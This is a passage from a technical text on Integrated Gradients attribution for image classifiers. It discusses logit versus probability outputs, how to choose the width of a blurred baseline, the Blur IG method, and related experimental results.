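| 2, −1 | Target | 0 | 6 |

In the middle row, the baseline is firmly in the other class, but the logit scores sum to zero because only that class's logit has changed. In the bottom row, the baseline is as firmly in the target class as the input is, but the logit scores still sum to 6. The argument from completeness therefore doesn't support the class condition if F is a logit.

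With probabilities and two classes, the argument works because the target's probability must be above ½ at the input and below ½ at any baseline in the other class. With more classes it can fail. For example, the target might be the top class at the input with probability 0.3, but have probability 0.4 at a baseline where another class has 0.6. The scores would then sum to −0.1. The margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, always fits the condition. It is positive exactly when the classifier picks the target, so with any baseline in another class, the scores sum to more than the input's own margin.

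Probabilities also bring the other classes into the map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps inside a network. The same identity applies to the gradients that IG collects. If p_c and z_c are the target's probability and logit, and k runs over all the classes, then

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × Σₖ pₖ × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

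Each rival counts in proportion to p_c × pₖ. With two classes, this product is 0.25 when they are tied and 0.0099 when the target has a probability of 0.99. Other things being equal, a probability map therefore draws most heavily on the part of the path where the target and a rival both have substantial probability. This is a smooth version of the yes-or-no argument, since a path that stays deep inside the target class gives rivals almost no weight. The weighting also explains why the identity of a third class matters. If the path passes from "submarine" to "killer whale", most of the map comes from comparing those two classes.

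Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue that IG should use probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that amount can vary from image to image, so two networks could give identical probabilities for every image and still have very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which logits the network learns, and a map of the logits may partly reflect an accident of training.

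The experimental results are mixed, however. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested a variant of IG whose path adds an image's dominant structure before its fine detail. Across three image collections and three networks, switching from probabilities to logits lowered the maps' DiffID score (insertion score minus deletion score) in all nine combinations, and the average fell from 0.405 to about 0.276. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which checks whether maps find a planted trigger, reports that integration-based methods did better with logits.

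With a planted trigger, the experimenters know what the map should highlight. Insertion and deletion, as Petsiuk and colleagues defined them, track the target's probability, so they may favour maps of that probability. But a planted trigger is unusually simple evidence, and ordinary photographs may behave differently. Probabilities or margins are still the better choice for a user who relies on the class condition, because they depend on how the target compares with competing classes.

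### How well ablation paths work

Sagemüller and Verdier report that ablation paths can compete with existing methods on established benchmarks, while giving more detailed information and better ways to check an explanation. A benchmark such as the pointing game would miss most of that detail. It requires reducing the path to a single map, for instance by averaging each pixel's mask value over time, and then uses only the map's highest point, so the order in which the rest of the picture disappears would not affect the score.

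The method takes much more computing time than IG because the search for the best path recomputes gradients after each revision, whereas IG computes them once along a single path. With 20 points on the path and 100 revisions, for example, the search would need 2,000 gradient calculations, several times more than IG usually needs. Sagemüller and Verdier accept the extra computation in exchange for the additional information in the path.

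A more serious problem is that the search can find a mask whose fine, irregular pattern acts as an adversarial example, keeping the output high even though nothing recognisable remains of the object. The path then gets an excellent retaining score but explains very little. Fong and Vedaldi had the same problem with single masks and smoothed them to reduce it. An ablation path gives the search more freedom because it has a different mask at each moment. The rule that mask values never go down may help a little, since a pattern that works at t = 0.3 has to remain part of every later mask. IG avoids the problem because it doesn't search for a path.

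The class condition doesn't determine which out-of-class baseline to use, so with a blurred copy one still has to choose the size of the blur. If several blurs are all strong enough to take the image out of its class, their paths end at similar pictures and all cross the decision boundary, so the best path may not change much between them. We have no reason to expect the same stability from a blur so weak that the classifier still recognises the object.

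## How wide the blur should be

Researchers have used blur widths from 3 to 50 pixels, often without explaining why. The most common choice, σ = 10, comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who say only that it makes an image look significantly blurred. The blur has to be wide enough to stop the classifier from recognising the object, but a wider blur also makes the baseline less like the input and less like a photograph.

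### Testing the usual widths

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) examined the blur widths used by Samek and colleagues (σ = 3) and Petsiuk and colleagues (σ = 5) on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier that takes 224 × 224 pixel images. At both widths, the classifier can still give the target class a probability well above 0 on the blurred copy. At σ = 10 the probability was approximately 0, so they adopted that value. They don't report how many images failed at the narrower widths, or whether any failed at 10, so 10 is a reasonable default for this network but may not work for every image.

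A blur that is too narrow also distorts the insertion score, which starts from a blurred copy of the image. If the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.5 on that copy, the curve starts at 0.5, and even a random ranking will score well.

Brunke and colleagues then asked whether several supposedly neutral baselines lead to the same explanation. They used RISE, the attribution method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the insertion and deletion scores. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times, weights each mask by the probability the classifier gives the target class, and averages the masks. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

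The original RISE replaces hidden pixels with ImageNet's average colour. Brunke and colleagues also tried black, grey, white and a blurred copy with σ = 10, using 16,384 masks for each map. To make sure that the random masks weren't causing the differences, they kept only images for which independent runs gave nearly the same map. Changing the baseline changed how many people the map highlighted in one image, and moved the highlight between a bird's left wing and its feet in another. They show four such images, so the problem exists, but we can't tell from these how common it is.

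The baseline also changed which attribution method scored better in a pixel-removal test. The test compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map on a photograph of a flamingo, removing the highest-ranked pixels first. RISE scored better when blurred pixels replaced the removed ones, and Grad-CAM scored better when the average colour did. RISE uses the average colour to make its own maps, so one might expect it to have had the advantage there. This is a single image, so it only slightly weakens the suspicion that blur-based tests favour blur-based maps.

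Brunke and colleagues tested methods that hide pixels, not IG. Their experiments still confirm on real photographs that baselines with near-zero outputs can produce different explanations, as the two-pixel example showed.

More recent work also favours σ = 10 over much wider blurs. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, used it for insertion and deletion tests on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier. They also used it as the maximum blur in Blur IG, a method whose path consists of blurred copies of the input. The software's default maximum of 50 did worse on every metric they report. One of those metrics, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline, involves no blurring, so the advantage of σ = 10 can't come only from using the same width in the method and the test.

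### Choosing σ by the classifier's uncertainty

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, set σ by a rule instead of a fixed number. Their aim is to find the pixels that make a classifier unsure, so the output they attribute is the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class is equally likely. For each classification task, Perez and colleagues blur whole images and choose the smallest blur width σ that maximises this entropy. They hide pixels by blurring them at this width when they evaluate attribution maps. They also use the rule to set the maximum blur in Blur IG, averaging the entropy over the training images.

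Blurring is a way to hide pixels without replacing them with values that produce images very unlike the training data. But a very wide blur also takes images outside the training distribution, so σ should be the smallest value that hides the pixels. The danger of a larger σ showed up in a test on a classifier that detects bags under the eyes in photographs of celebrities. The test blurred the pixels that an attribution map identified as sources of the classifier's uncertainty, then measured how much of the uncertainty disappeared. The best attribution methods did worse with an arbitrarily large σ than with the σ selected by this rule.

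The rule needs some care when used to choose a baseline for IG. With two classes, such as "bags under the eyes" and "no bags", entropy is highest when each has a probability of ½. A baseline at that point lies on the decision boundary, so the IG attributions sum to at most ½. With 1,000 classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.001, so a blur that comes close to this maximum also brings the target's probability close to zero. The rule is better suited to Perez and colleagues' purpose of explaining uncertainty, because a classifier that is as unsure as possible is a natural reference point for that.

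Another difficulty is that entropy may level off instead of reaching a clear peak. Suppose that in a two-class task it is 0.690 at σ = 8 and rises to 0.692 at σ = 20. Applied strictly, the rule selects σ = 20, although the extra blur barely raises the entropy. It would be more sensible to use the smallest σ whose entropy is within, say, 1% of the maximum.

With many classes, entropy is still a useful second check because it reveals confident mistakes, such as labelling the blurred killer whale "submarine". In those cases, the target's probability and the entropy are both low.

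### The lower and upper bounds

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off between removing information and avoiding artefacts. A slight blur creates almost no artefacts but removes hardly any information. A wider blur removes more information but is more likely to create artefacts, and a very wide one leaves a nearly single-colour image. They measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs at several blur widths and chose σ = 14, since they required accuracy to drop to zero on completely blurred images.

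Brunke and colleagues chose 10 for the same network and image size. The stricter criterion probably explains the difference. Accuracy reaches zero only when the network misclassifies even the most recognisable photographs, and it will misclassify a typical photograph with less blur.

For a single image, there are two ways to define the lower bound. One is the smallest σ at which the target class no longer has the highest probability, which is the class condition. The other is the smallest σ at which the target's probability falls below some fraction τ of its original value, so that

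F(x') ≤ τ × F(x)

By completeness, the IG scores then sum to at least (1 − τ) × F(x). With τ = 0.1, the map accounts for at least 90% of the classifier's output. *Ablation Path Saliency* makes a similar assumption, that F is near 1 at the input and near 0 at the baseline. Requiring both conditions is best, because with 1,000 classes the output for the target class could fall to 0.08 and still be the highest.

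The upper bound is harder to determine, but it depends partly on when the blur removes the input's structure. In the earlier stripe example, stripes with a period of about 5.3σ kept half their contrast after blurring. For a 224-pixel image, that period is 53 pixels at σ = 10, about a quarter of the image's width, and the full width at σ = 42. Beyond that point, the baseline is close to a single colour and has the colour blindness that blurring was meant to fix. Blur IG's default maximum of 50 exceeds this limit for 224-pixel images, though Xu and colleagues wanted a nearly uniform image there, since they recommend blurring until no information remains.

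The upper bound also depends on how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar images, and none of these papers gives a number for this. Perez and colleagues compare their chosen σ with an arbitrarily large one, which shows that the problem exists but not at what σ it begins.

Brocki and Chung estimated how much artefacts matter at σ = 14. They blurred the pixels that an attribution map ranked highest and recorded the loss of accuracy, then did the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. As a control, they repeated both tests with the map of another image, chosen at random and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. This map has no information about which pixels matter in the image being blurred, so any difference between the two control tests should come from the shapes of the blurred patches. The estimated effect of artefacts was small enough that they could rank four attribution methods.

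Repeating this measurement at larger values of σ could show where artefacts start to dominate, but it would only be a rough guide for IG. Brocki and Chung's images have blurred patches next to sharp ones, while an IG baseline is blurred all over, and blending it with the original image never creates a patch with an edge.

### A procedure for one image

None of these papers gives a complete procedure for choosing the σ of an IG baseline. The procedure below combines the class condition, a limit on the target's probability, and Perez and colleagues' preference for the smallest adequate blur.

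1. Choose a threshold τ and a list of widths in increasing order, ending at the largest σ you are willing to use.
2. Run the classifier on the input and record F(x), the probability of the target class.
3. Blur the input at each width, run the classifier on each copy, and record the target's probability and the top class.
4. Call a width acceptable if the top class is not the target and the target's probability is at most τ × F(x).
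5. Select the smallest acceptable width for which every larger width on the list is also acceptable.
6. If there is no such width, report this and consider a different kind of baseline.

The table shows the procedure applied to three 224 × 224-pixel photographs, with τ = 0.1. All the figures are invented. Each cell gives the probability of the target class, followed by the classifier's top-ranked class. The list stops at σ = 16, slightly above Brocki and Chung's 14.

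| σ | Goldfinch | School bus | Seashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.96, goldfinch | 0.98, school bus | 0.90, seashore |
| 2 | 0.91, goldfinch | 0.94, school bus | 0.89, seashore |
| 4 | 0.62, goldfinch | 0.71, school bus | 0.86, seashore |
| 6 | 0.21, lemon | 0.31, school bus | 0.80, seashore |
| 8 | 0.06, lemon | 0.07, streetcar | 0.74, seashore |
| 10 | 0.03, lemon | 0.44, school bus | 0.66, seashore |
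| 12 | 0.02, lemon | 0.29, school bus | 0.60, seashore |
| 14 | 0.01, lemon | 0.08, moving van | 0.55, seashore |
| 16 | 0.01, lemon | 0.04, moving van | 0.52, seashore |

The goldfinch is the easy case. At σ = 6 the classifier no longer predicts goldfinch, but it still gives that class a probability of 0.21, which is above the threshold of 0.096. At σ = 8 the probability is 0.06, and every wider blur also passes, so the procedure selects 8. IG then distributes 0.90 among the pixels, compared with 0.75 at σ = 6. A user who wants more precision could also test σ = 7.

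The classifier stops labeling the image a school bus at σ = 8, resumes at 10, and stops again at 14. This could happen if a moderate blur made the windows look like a streetcar's, and a wider blur then removed the windows and left a large yellow block. Real classifiers' predictions also change as blur increases. When Xu and colleagues blurred a recording of a violin, an audio classifier's prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, and eventually to silence.

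Bisection would miss the bus's return to its class. This method repeatedly tests the middle of a range and discards half of it, on the assumption that all widths above an acceptable one are also acceptable. Starting from 0 and 16, it would test σ = 8 and find it acceptable, then test 4 and 6 and reject both. It would select 8 without trying 10 or 12. If the bus had returned to its class at σ = 16, a bisection that checked the end of the range could have wrongly rejected every width as too narrow.

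Trying every blur width on the list avoids both errors. This takes eight extra classifier runs per image, which is little computation compared with IG.

It is debatable whether σ = 8 would be a bad choice for the bus. It meets both conditions, IG would work normally from it, and it preserves more of the photograph than σ = 14 does. But the low output at σ = 8 looks like an accident of that width, and with a slightly different crop the classifier might label the blurred image a bus again. Step 5 therefore selects σ = 14. Sagemüller and Verdier make a similar choice in *Ablation Path Saliency*. Their paths can also cross the decision boundary more than once, and when they need a single mask, they take the last point at which the target class still ranks first.

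For the seashore, no width on the list is acceptable. The classifier seems to rely on broad bands of colour, which survive every blur. Continuing to σ = 50 might change the class, but the baseline would then be almost a single colour. The sweep still shows that the detail removed by a σ = 16 blur accounts for only 0.38 of the 0.90 output. An IG map from that baseline would correctly divide up the 0.38, but it should not be presented as an explanation of why the classifier chose "seashore".

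### One width for the whole dataset or one for each image

Brocki and Chung use one σ for the whole of ImageNet, and Perez and colleagues use one for each task. A single width makes maps easier to compare, since every map shows the effect of adding back detail at the same scale. If one image's baseline uses σ = 4 and another's uses σ = 14, the second map will include coarser features even if the classifier treats both images the same way. Choosing the width by running the classifier also makes two classifiers harder to compare, because they may have different baselines for the same photograph.

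However, a single width suits some images badly. In the earlier examples, a width large enough for the steel arch bridge would blur the Maltese dog more than necessary. Xu and colleagues note that blurring destroys a feature sooner if its pixels vary less in brightness, so even two photographs of the same bridge may need different widths.

Murphy and Shrestha come closest to an experimental comparison, although they varied random noise instead of blur. Their attribution method, Reveal-IG, ends its path at a set of noisy copies of the input. They tried both a fixed amount of noise and an amount chosen for each image. For the second, they used binary search to find the most noise that kept the average target logit at 95% or more of its original value.

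The best fixed amount beat the per-image amount on three of four metrics, but the gap clearly exceeded the margin of error on only one. The per-image amount did slightly better on the fourth, which measures how well attribution stays inside the object's outline. The comparison also favours the fixed amount because it was the best of six that Murphy and Shrestha tried on the same images. So adapting the amount to each image doesn't necessarily improve the maps, but the evidence against it is weak and concerns a different kind of perturbation.

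Choosing a width for each image makes most sense when the user wants to explain one prediction and needs the class condition to hold. For a study of many images, a reasonable compromise is to run the sweep on a sample, choose a σ that is acceptable for, say, 95% of the sample, and list the images for which it fails.

In either case, it is worth checking whether the map depends heavily on the exact width. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) did this for Fong and Vedaldi's mask method, comparing maps at a blur radius of 10 with maps at 5 and 30. The maps were highly sensitive to the radius for an ordinary ResNet-50, but much more stable for one trained to resist adversarial examples. IG doesn't need to search for a mask, and some of the sensitivity may come from that search, since its result can also change with its random starting point.

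Bansal and colleagues also found that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset did not reflect how much individual maps changed. So even if the average score at σ = 10 is good, the map for a particular image may look different at σ = 8 or 12. The simplest way to check is to compute IG at those widths too.

### Image size and kernel size

Because σ is in pixels, the same value means a stronger blur on a smaller image. The effect on a striped pattern depends only on the ratio of σ to the period, so σ must grow in proportion to the image's width to have the same visible effect. A σ of 10 on a 224-pixel image corresponds to about 5.7 at 128 pixels, 13.3 at 299 and 17.1 at 384. The Distill study's σ of 20, on 299-pixel images, corresponds to about 15 at 224 pixels.

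Whether the program blurs the image before or after shrinking it matters for the same reason. Suppose a photograph measures 1,024 pixels on its shorter side, and the program shrinks it to 256 before cropping it to 224. If the program applies a σ = 10 blur before shrinking, the blur has an effective σ of only 2.5 in the image the classifier receives, which is narrower than the widths Brunke and colleagues found too weak.

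Scaling σ in this way gives only a starting point for a new sweep, because a different network may rely on different details and the object may fill more or less of the frame.

The kernel also has to grow with σ. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) blurs masks with PyTorch and sets the kernel size to about 8σ + 1, the same as scikit-image's default. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses 2⌈3σ⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For σ = 10, these rules give kernels 81 and 61 pixels wide. Either rule is adequate, because cutting the bell curve off at 3σ makes the true standard deviation only about 1% smaller than the nominal one, and cutting it off at 4σ makes almost no difference.

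Keeping the kernel size fixed during a sweep over σ limits how wide the blur can get, which can make the results misleading. With the 31-pixel kernel from the earlier example, a nominal σ of 10 gives a true standard deviation of about 7.6 pixels, a nominal σ of 12 gives 8.0, and no setting gives more than 8.9. The goldfinch needs a true σ of 8, so it would not pass until the nominal σ reached 12. The school bus needs a true σ of 14, which no setting would produce. The target's probability would level off as the nominal σ increased, and the user might conclude that the classifier relies on coarse features when the blur had actually stopped getting wider.

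You can check the code by blurring a black image that has a single white pixel in the middle. The result should be a round spot whose brightness spreads along each axis with a standard deviation of σ.

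## Blur Integrated Gradients: using the blur itself as the path

Xu and colleagues developed Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), which varies the blur width along the path instead of using a single width. The path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it, so large shapes appear first and fine texture last. IG with a blurred baseline can start from the same image, but it fades in all the missing detail at the same rate.

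### The path and its formula

Let L(α) be the input blurred at scale α, with L(0) = x. This α grows with the blur, unlike the one in the IG formula, which runs from 0 to 1. The kernel is

exp(−(u² + v²)/α) / (πα)

Matching the Blur Integrated Gradients kernel to the usual Gaussian formula gives σ² = α/2. Xu and colleagues call α the variance, but it is the sum of the variances along the two axes. Setting σ = √α makes the blur about 41% too wide.

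The score of pixel i is the general path integral applied to these images:

Blur IGᵢ = ∫ [∂F/∂Lᵢ at L(α)] × [dLᵢ/dα] dα, from α = ∞ down to α = 0

A program has to stop at some maximum, α_max. With s steps and αₖ = k × α_max/s, the sum is

Blur IGᵢ ≈ −(α_max/s) × Σₖ [∂F/∂Lᵢ at L(αₖ)] × [dLᵢ/dα at αₖ], for k = 1 to s

The minus sign is needed because α decreases along the path. The published sum omits it, which would reverse the sign of every score. The program computes dLᵢ/dα numerically by comparing two slightly different blurs. By completeness, the scores sum to F(x) minus the output for the most blurred image.

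Steps spaced evenly in α are spaced very unevenly in σ. With 50 steps and a maximum σ of 10, only 4 steps fall at σ = 3 or below, while 32 fall above σ = 6. If the classifier relies on fine detail, it is better to space the steps evenly in σ and weight each one by the change in α it covers. This puts 15 steps at σ = 3 or below.

Gaussian blurring obeys the diffusion equation, which also describes heat spreading through a metal plate:

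dL/dα = ¼∇²L

The Laplacian, ∇²L, is roughly the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel. A pixel brighter than its surroundings therefore gets darker as the blur increases. Lindeberg writes the equation with a factor of ½ because he measures scale by σ², and substituting σ² = α/2 turns the ½ into ¼.

If we put this into the integral, each moment's contribution is the classifier's gradient times the Laplacian of the blurred image. The Laplacian is large near edges and spots about the size of the current blur width, so Xu and colleagues can give each contribution a scale as well as a position. In their jackfruit example, the stem and overall shape matter while the image is still blurred, and the spiky texture matters once it is nearly sharp.

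### Why Gaussian blur

Xu and colleagues worry that altering an image can add features as well as remove them, in which case the classifier's output may change because of something that was never in the photograph. They borrow a condition called causality from scale-space theory, the study of images at different levels of blur. It requires that as the blur increases, a pixel that is a local maximum of brightness must not get brighter, and a local minimum must not get darker.

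The diffusion equation guarantees this. At a local maximum the Laplacian is zero or negative, so the brightness cannot rise, and the reverse holds at a minimum.

Gaussian blur is the only method that satisfies causality and several other conditions, according to a theorem that Xu and colleagues take from Lindeberg. The method must replace each pixel with a weighted sum of pixels, using the same weights everywhere, and must treat left and right, up and down, and the two axes alike. It must also vary continuously with scale, and blurring by one amount and then another must equal a single blur by the total. A plain average over a square fails this last condition, because applying it twice gives more weight to the centre than to the edges.

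In outline, the last two conditions mean that the whole path comes from repeating one tiny blurring step. That step can use only a pixel's immediate surroundings, since otherwise something far away could brighten a local maximum. If it also treats all directions alike and never brightens a maximum, it must be a multiple of the Laplacian. Repeating the step produces a Gaussian blur.

This argument is exact for continuous images. Lindeberg shows that, on a pixel grid, the kernel with the corresponding properties uses Bessel functions and differs slightly from a sampled Gaussian. The difference matters mainly below σ = 1, a small part of the path but one where a classifier may be picking up fine texture.

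Fading from noise badly violates causality. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightnesses 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in the photograph and 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in the noise. Halfway through the fade, the values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the middle pixel has become a bright spot that appears in neither image. Xu and colleagues blame such spots for the false highlights in the starfish image.

Fading from black creates no new peaks, because it multiplies every pixel by the same number. It does make local minima darker, so it satisfies only a weaker form of the condition.

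IG with a blurred baseline can violate causality too. For example, a faint spot of brightness 0.3 might sit on a background of 0.2, close to a large white area. A wide blur might raise both the spot and its background to 0.5. Moving a tenth of the way from the original image to the blurred image brightens the spot to 0.32, and it is still a local maximum. Under gradual blurring, the spot would fade into its background before the white area spread over it.

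Causality does not prevent Gaussian blur from increasing the number of peaks and troughs in two dimensions, although this never happens in one dimension. Lindeberg's *Scale-space for N-D discrete signals* gives an example due to Lifshitz and Pizer. If brightness is treated as height, the image has two hills of different heights, joined by a narrow ridge that slopes up all the way from the lower top to the higher one. The lower top is therefore not a peak. Blurring lowers the ridge faster than the hills, so the lower hill becomes a separate peak.

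More importantly, the causality condition concerns brightness, not what a classifier recognises. Smoothness can itself be evidence for a class. When a classifier begins to identify a violin recording as a singing bowl as it is blurred, the blur has in effect added evidence for the bowl while still satisfying causality.

### Reading the scale of the evidence

The clearest use of Blur IG is to find out how much detail a classifier needs. In the earlier example of the Maltese dog and the steel arch bridge, most of the attribution on Inception-ResNet-v2, an ImageNet network, falls below σ = 3 for the dog and between σ = 6 and σ = 3 for the bridge. Xu and colleagues point out that dogs fill as much of the frame as bridges in ImageNet, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the network needs fine detail to tell dog breeds apart.

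The dog's overall shape may still matter to the classifier even if Blur IG gives it little credit. Blur IG gives credit when the output changes, and if the classifier needs both a coarse feature and a fine one, the output changes only when the fine one appears. Suppose an image has stripes with a period of 80 pixels on one side and 8 pixels on the other, and the output is the product of the two sets' remaining contrasts. IG from a plain grey baseline gives each set half the credit. Blur IG, starting from a complete blur, gives the fine stripes 99% and the coarse stripes 1%, although removing either set would reduce the output to zero.

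This effect disappears if the classifier is linear in the pixels, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. Blur IG and IG from the same blurred copy therefore give identical maps. The two methods differ only to the extent that the classifier responds differently to their in-between images.

Xu and colleagues also describe Blur IG as biased towards shape. In a photograph of a baboon, IG highlights the pink face and bottom when the baseline is a grey-scale copy, and light areas when the baseline is black, while Blur IG highlights the head and limbs.

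In another example, the network correctly labels a container "eggnog". Blur IG highlights the packaging label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlight the top of the container. When Xu and colleagues gave the network images of similar containers without the label, it classified them as "water jug". This is good evidence for the Blur IG map because it comes from the classifier's behaviour, though it concerns only one kind of object.

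A larger test compared attribution maps for Inception-v1 with boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 9,684 ImageNet photographs. Each map's score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pixel inside the box outranks a random one outside it. Blur IG scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines. Grad-CAM did slightly better, at 0.742, and XRAI, which scores whole regions, reached 0.836.

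On 141 retinal scans, Blur IG had the highest area, 0.831, but IG with a black baseline was close behind at 0.828. On the F1 score, which combines how much of the marked area a map finds with how much of its highlighting is correct, IG with noise baselines scored 0.344, higher than Blur IG's 0.293. So the evidence that Blur IG locates objects or lesions better than IG is modest.

### The classes met along the path

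Along a path from a blurred image to the original photograph, a classifier usually predicts other classes before the right one. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if the in-between images are natural, the last wrong prediction should be an understandable mistake. They sampled 100 ImageNet classes, took 50 correctly classified images from each, and recorded the last wrong prediction on each path.

For lemons, the most common last wrong class was "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. For juncos, which are small birds, it was "stingray" with IG, which has little in common with a junco in meaning or shape.

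To make the comparison objective, they measured the distance between each wrong class and the true class in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. They counted the links from the two classes to their nearest common ancestor. The distance averaged 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. A test of whether the true difference exceeds 0.25 barely passed, with a t value of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. The difference is probably real, since it is about three standard errors above zero, but it is only about 6% of the distance.

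WordNet distance is also an odd measure of what a blur should preserve, because it is based on meaning and can penalise visual similarity that Xu and colleagues consider natural. They defend "ping-pong ball" as an answer for a lemon because the two have similar shapes, but a jackfruit is closer in meaning, so IG had the lower average distance for lemons.

These classes also affect the map, because a probability map depends most on the part of the path where the target and a rival class are both likely. That part often comes just before the target becomes the top prediction, so a Blur IG map for "lemon" may largely show what separates a lemon from a ping-pong ball. This comparison is easier to interpret than one with a stingray, but the user still hasn't chosen it.

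### Whether the method needs a baseline

Blur IG's path still needs a starting image, and the user has to set the maximum blur. Xu and colleagues say that the method eliminates the baseline parameter, but Sarpong and Commey list "blurred input" as its baseline. Xu and colleagues ask only that no information remain at the maximum blur. They don't say how to check this, and they don't require that the classifier no longer predict the target class.

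The claim is partly true, though. Changing the baseline in IG changes every image on the path except the input, but raising the maximum blur in Blur IG from σ = 10 to σ = 20 only adds a stretch to the beginning of the path. The new map is the old one plus the scores from that stretch, which sum to the change in output between σ = 20 and σ = 10. One run with a large maximum blur can therefore supply the maps for all smaller maximums.

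The extra stretch of the path can still affect the map when the output hardly changes, because large positive and negative scores may cancel in the total but remain visible in the map. A wider range also puts the same number of steps farther apart. With 50 steps and a maximum σ of 50, only 10 steps fall at σ = 10 or below if they are evenly spaced in σ, and only 2 if they are evenly spaced in α. This may partly explain why Murphy and Shrestha got worse results with a maximum of 50 than with 10.

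Google Cloud's *BlurBaselineConfig* is easy to confuse with Blur IG, which it cites as its motivation. It actually uses ordinary IG with a blurred baseline, following a straight path from the blurred image to the input. If the user doesn't set the blur width, the program uses a black image as the baseline.

### Later tests

Sagemüller and Verdier tried something similar in *Ablation Path Saliency*, letting the mask control how strongly to blur the image at each pixel instead of how far to fade that pixel into a blurred copy. This worked less well than fading. They suggest that the starting state had none of the finest detail, so the classifier probably treated it very differently from the original. Even a blur of σ = 1 leaves only 29% of the contrast of stripes with a period of 4 pixels, whereas a 5% fade leaves at least 95%. Their result is a reason for caution about blur paths, but their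 method searches for masks and Blur IG doesn't.

Two studies from 2026 tested Blur IG, both with a maximum σ of 10. Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 ImageNet images for most of their measures. The table gives their results for IG with a zero baseline and for Blur IG; higher is better in every column. The first two columns give the insertion score minus the deletion score. The first ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, and the second counts only positive attributions. Sensitivity-n hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the sum of their signed attributions predicts the change in the logit.

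| Network and method | Ranked by size | Positive scores only | Sensitivity-n | Share of positive attribution inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.518 |
| ResNet-50, Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| ViT-B/16, IG | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.471 |
| ViT-B/16, Blur IG | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.524 |

Blur IG is much better than IG at finding pixels that matter when the sign is ignored, but its signs are less trustworthy. On ResNet-50, its Sensitivity-n is indistinguishable from zero, so the sum of the scores for a random set of pixels is almost useless for predicting the effect of hiding them. This makes Blur IG a risky choice for finding which pixels counted against a class.

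In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) compared ten existing attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. Blur IG had the best average insertion and deletion scores of the ten on every network. On ResNet-18, its insertion score was 0.563, against 0.415 for IG. But the tests hid pixels by blurring them, and Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that this favoured Blur IG, whose path consists of blurred images. Murphy and Shrestha's insertion and deletion tests have the same weakness.

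One of Martino and Tschiatschek's measures, infidelity, adds random noise instead of blur and tests how well the map predicts the change in the logit. Blur IG had a lower error than IG on all six networks, including 0.061 against 0.104 on ResNet-18, which suggests that its advantage isn't only due to blur-based testing. However, infidelity can favour maps with small scores, because a map of zeros is wrong only by the size of the change. Several other methods also did as well as Blur IG or slightly better.

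Blur IG also takes longer to run than IG because it has to blur the image again at each step. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the extra computation per step as substantial. Kim and colleagues report almost no added computation for their own coarse-to-fine method, Spectral IG, which doesn't use blur.

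## A baseline with the same output as the input

Akhtar and Jalwana use a baseline with the same logits as the input. They reject the usual advice to choose one with a near-zero output, advice that *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows. The classifier puts their baseline in the target class with the same confidence as the input, so the baseline fails the class condition by design. They accept this because they want the gradients along the path to reflect how the classifier treats the input, not how it treats very different images.

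### Linear pieces

Their argument concerns networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its value on and outputting zero, each logit is a linear function of the D pixel values:

F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + b

The weights w are the gradient, and b is a constant called the bias. When a ReLU switches on or off, the image enters another linear piece, with different weights and usually a different bias. This description is exact only for logits, since softmax is not linear. It is also only approximate for networks such as ViT-B/16 that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs.

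A cross-fade from black to a photograph usually passes through many pieces. IG averages their weights in proportion to how much of the path lies in each piece. Most of these weights do not apply at the input, and Akhtar and Jalwana think including them can produce misleading scores.

The objection comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. They define a property called weak dependence, which requires an attribution map to be the same for every image in a piece and to depend only on that piece's weights and bias. The plain gradient has this property, but IG does not. Their example is a function of two inputs:

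- f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both are greater than 1
- f = 0 otherwise

With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives these scores:

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
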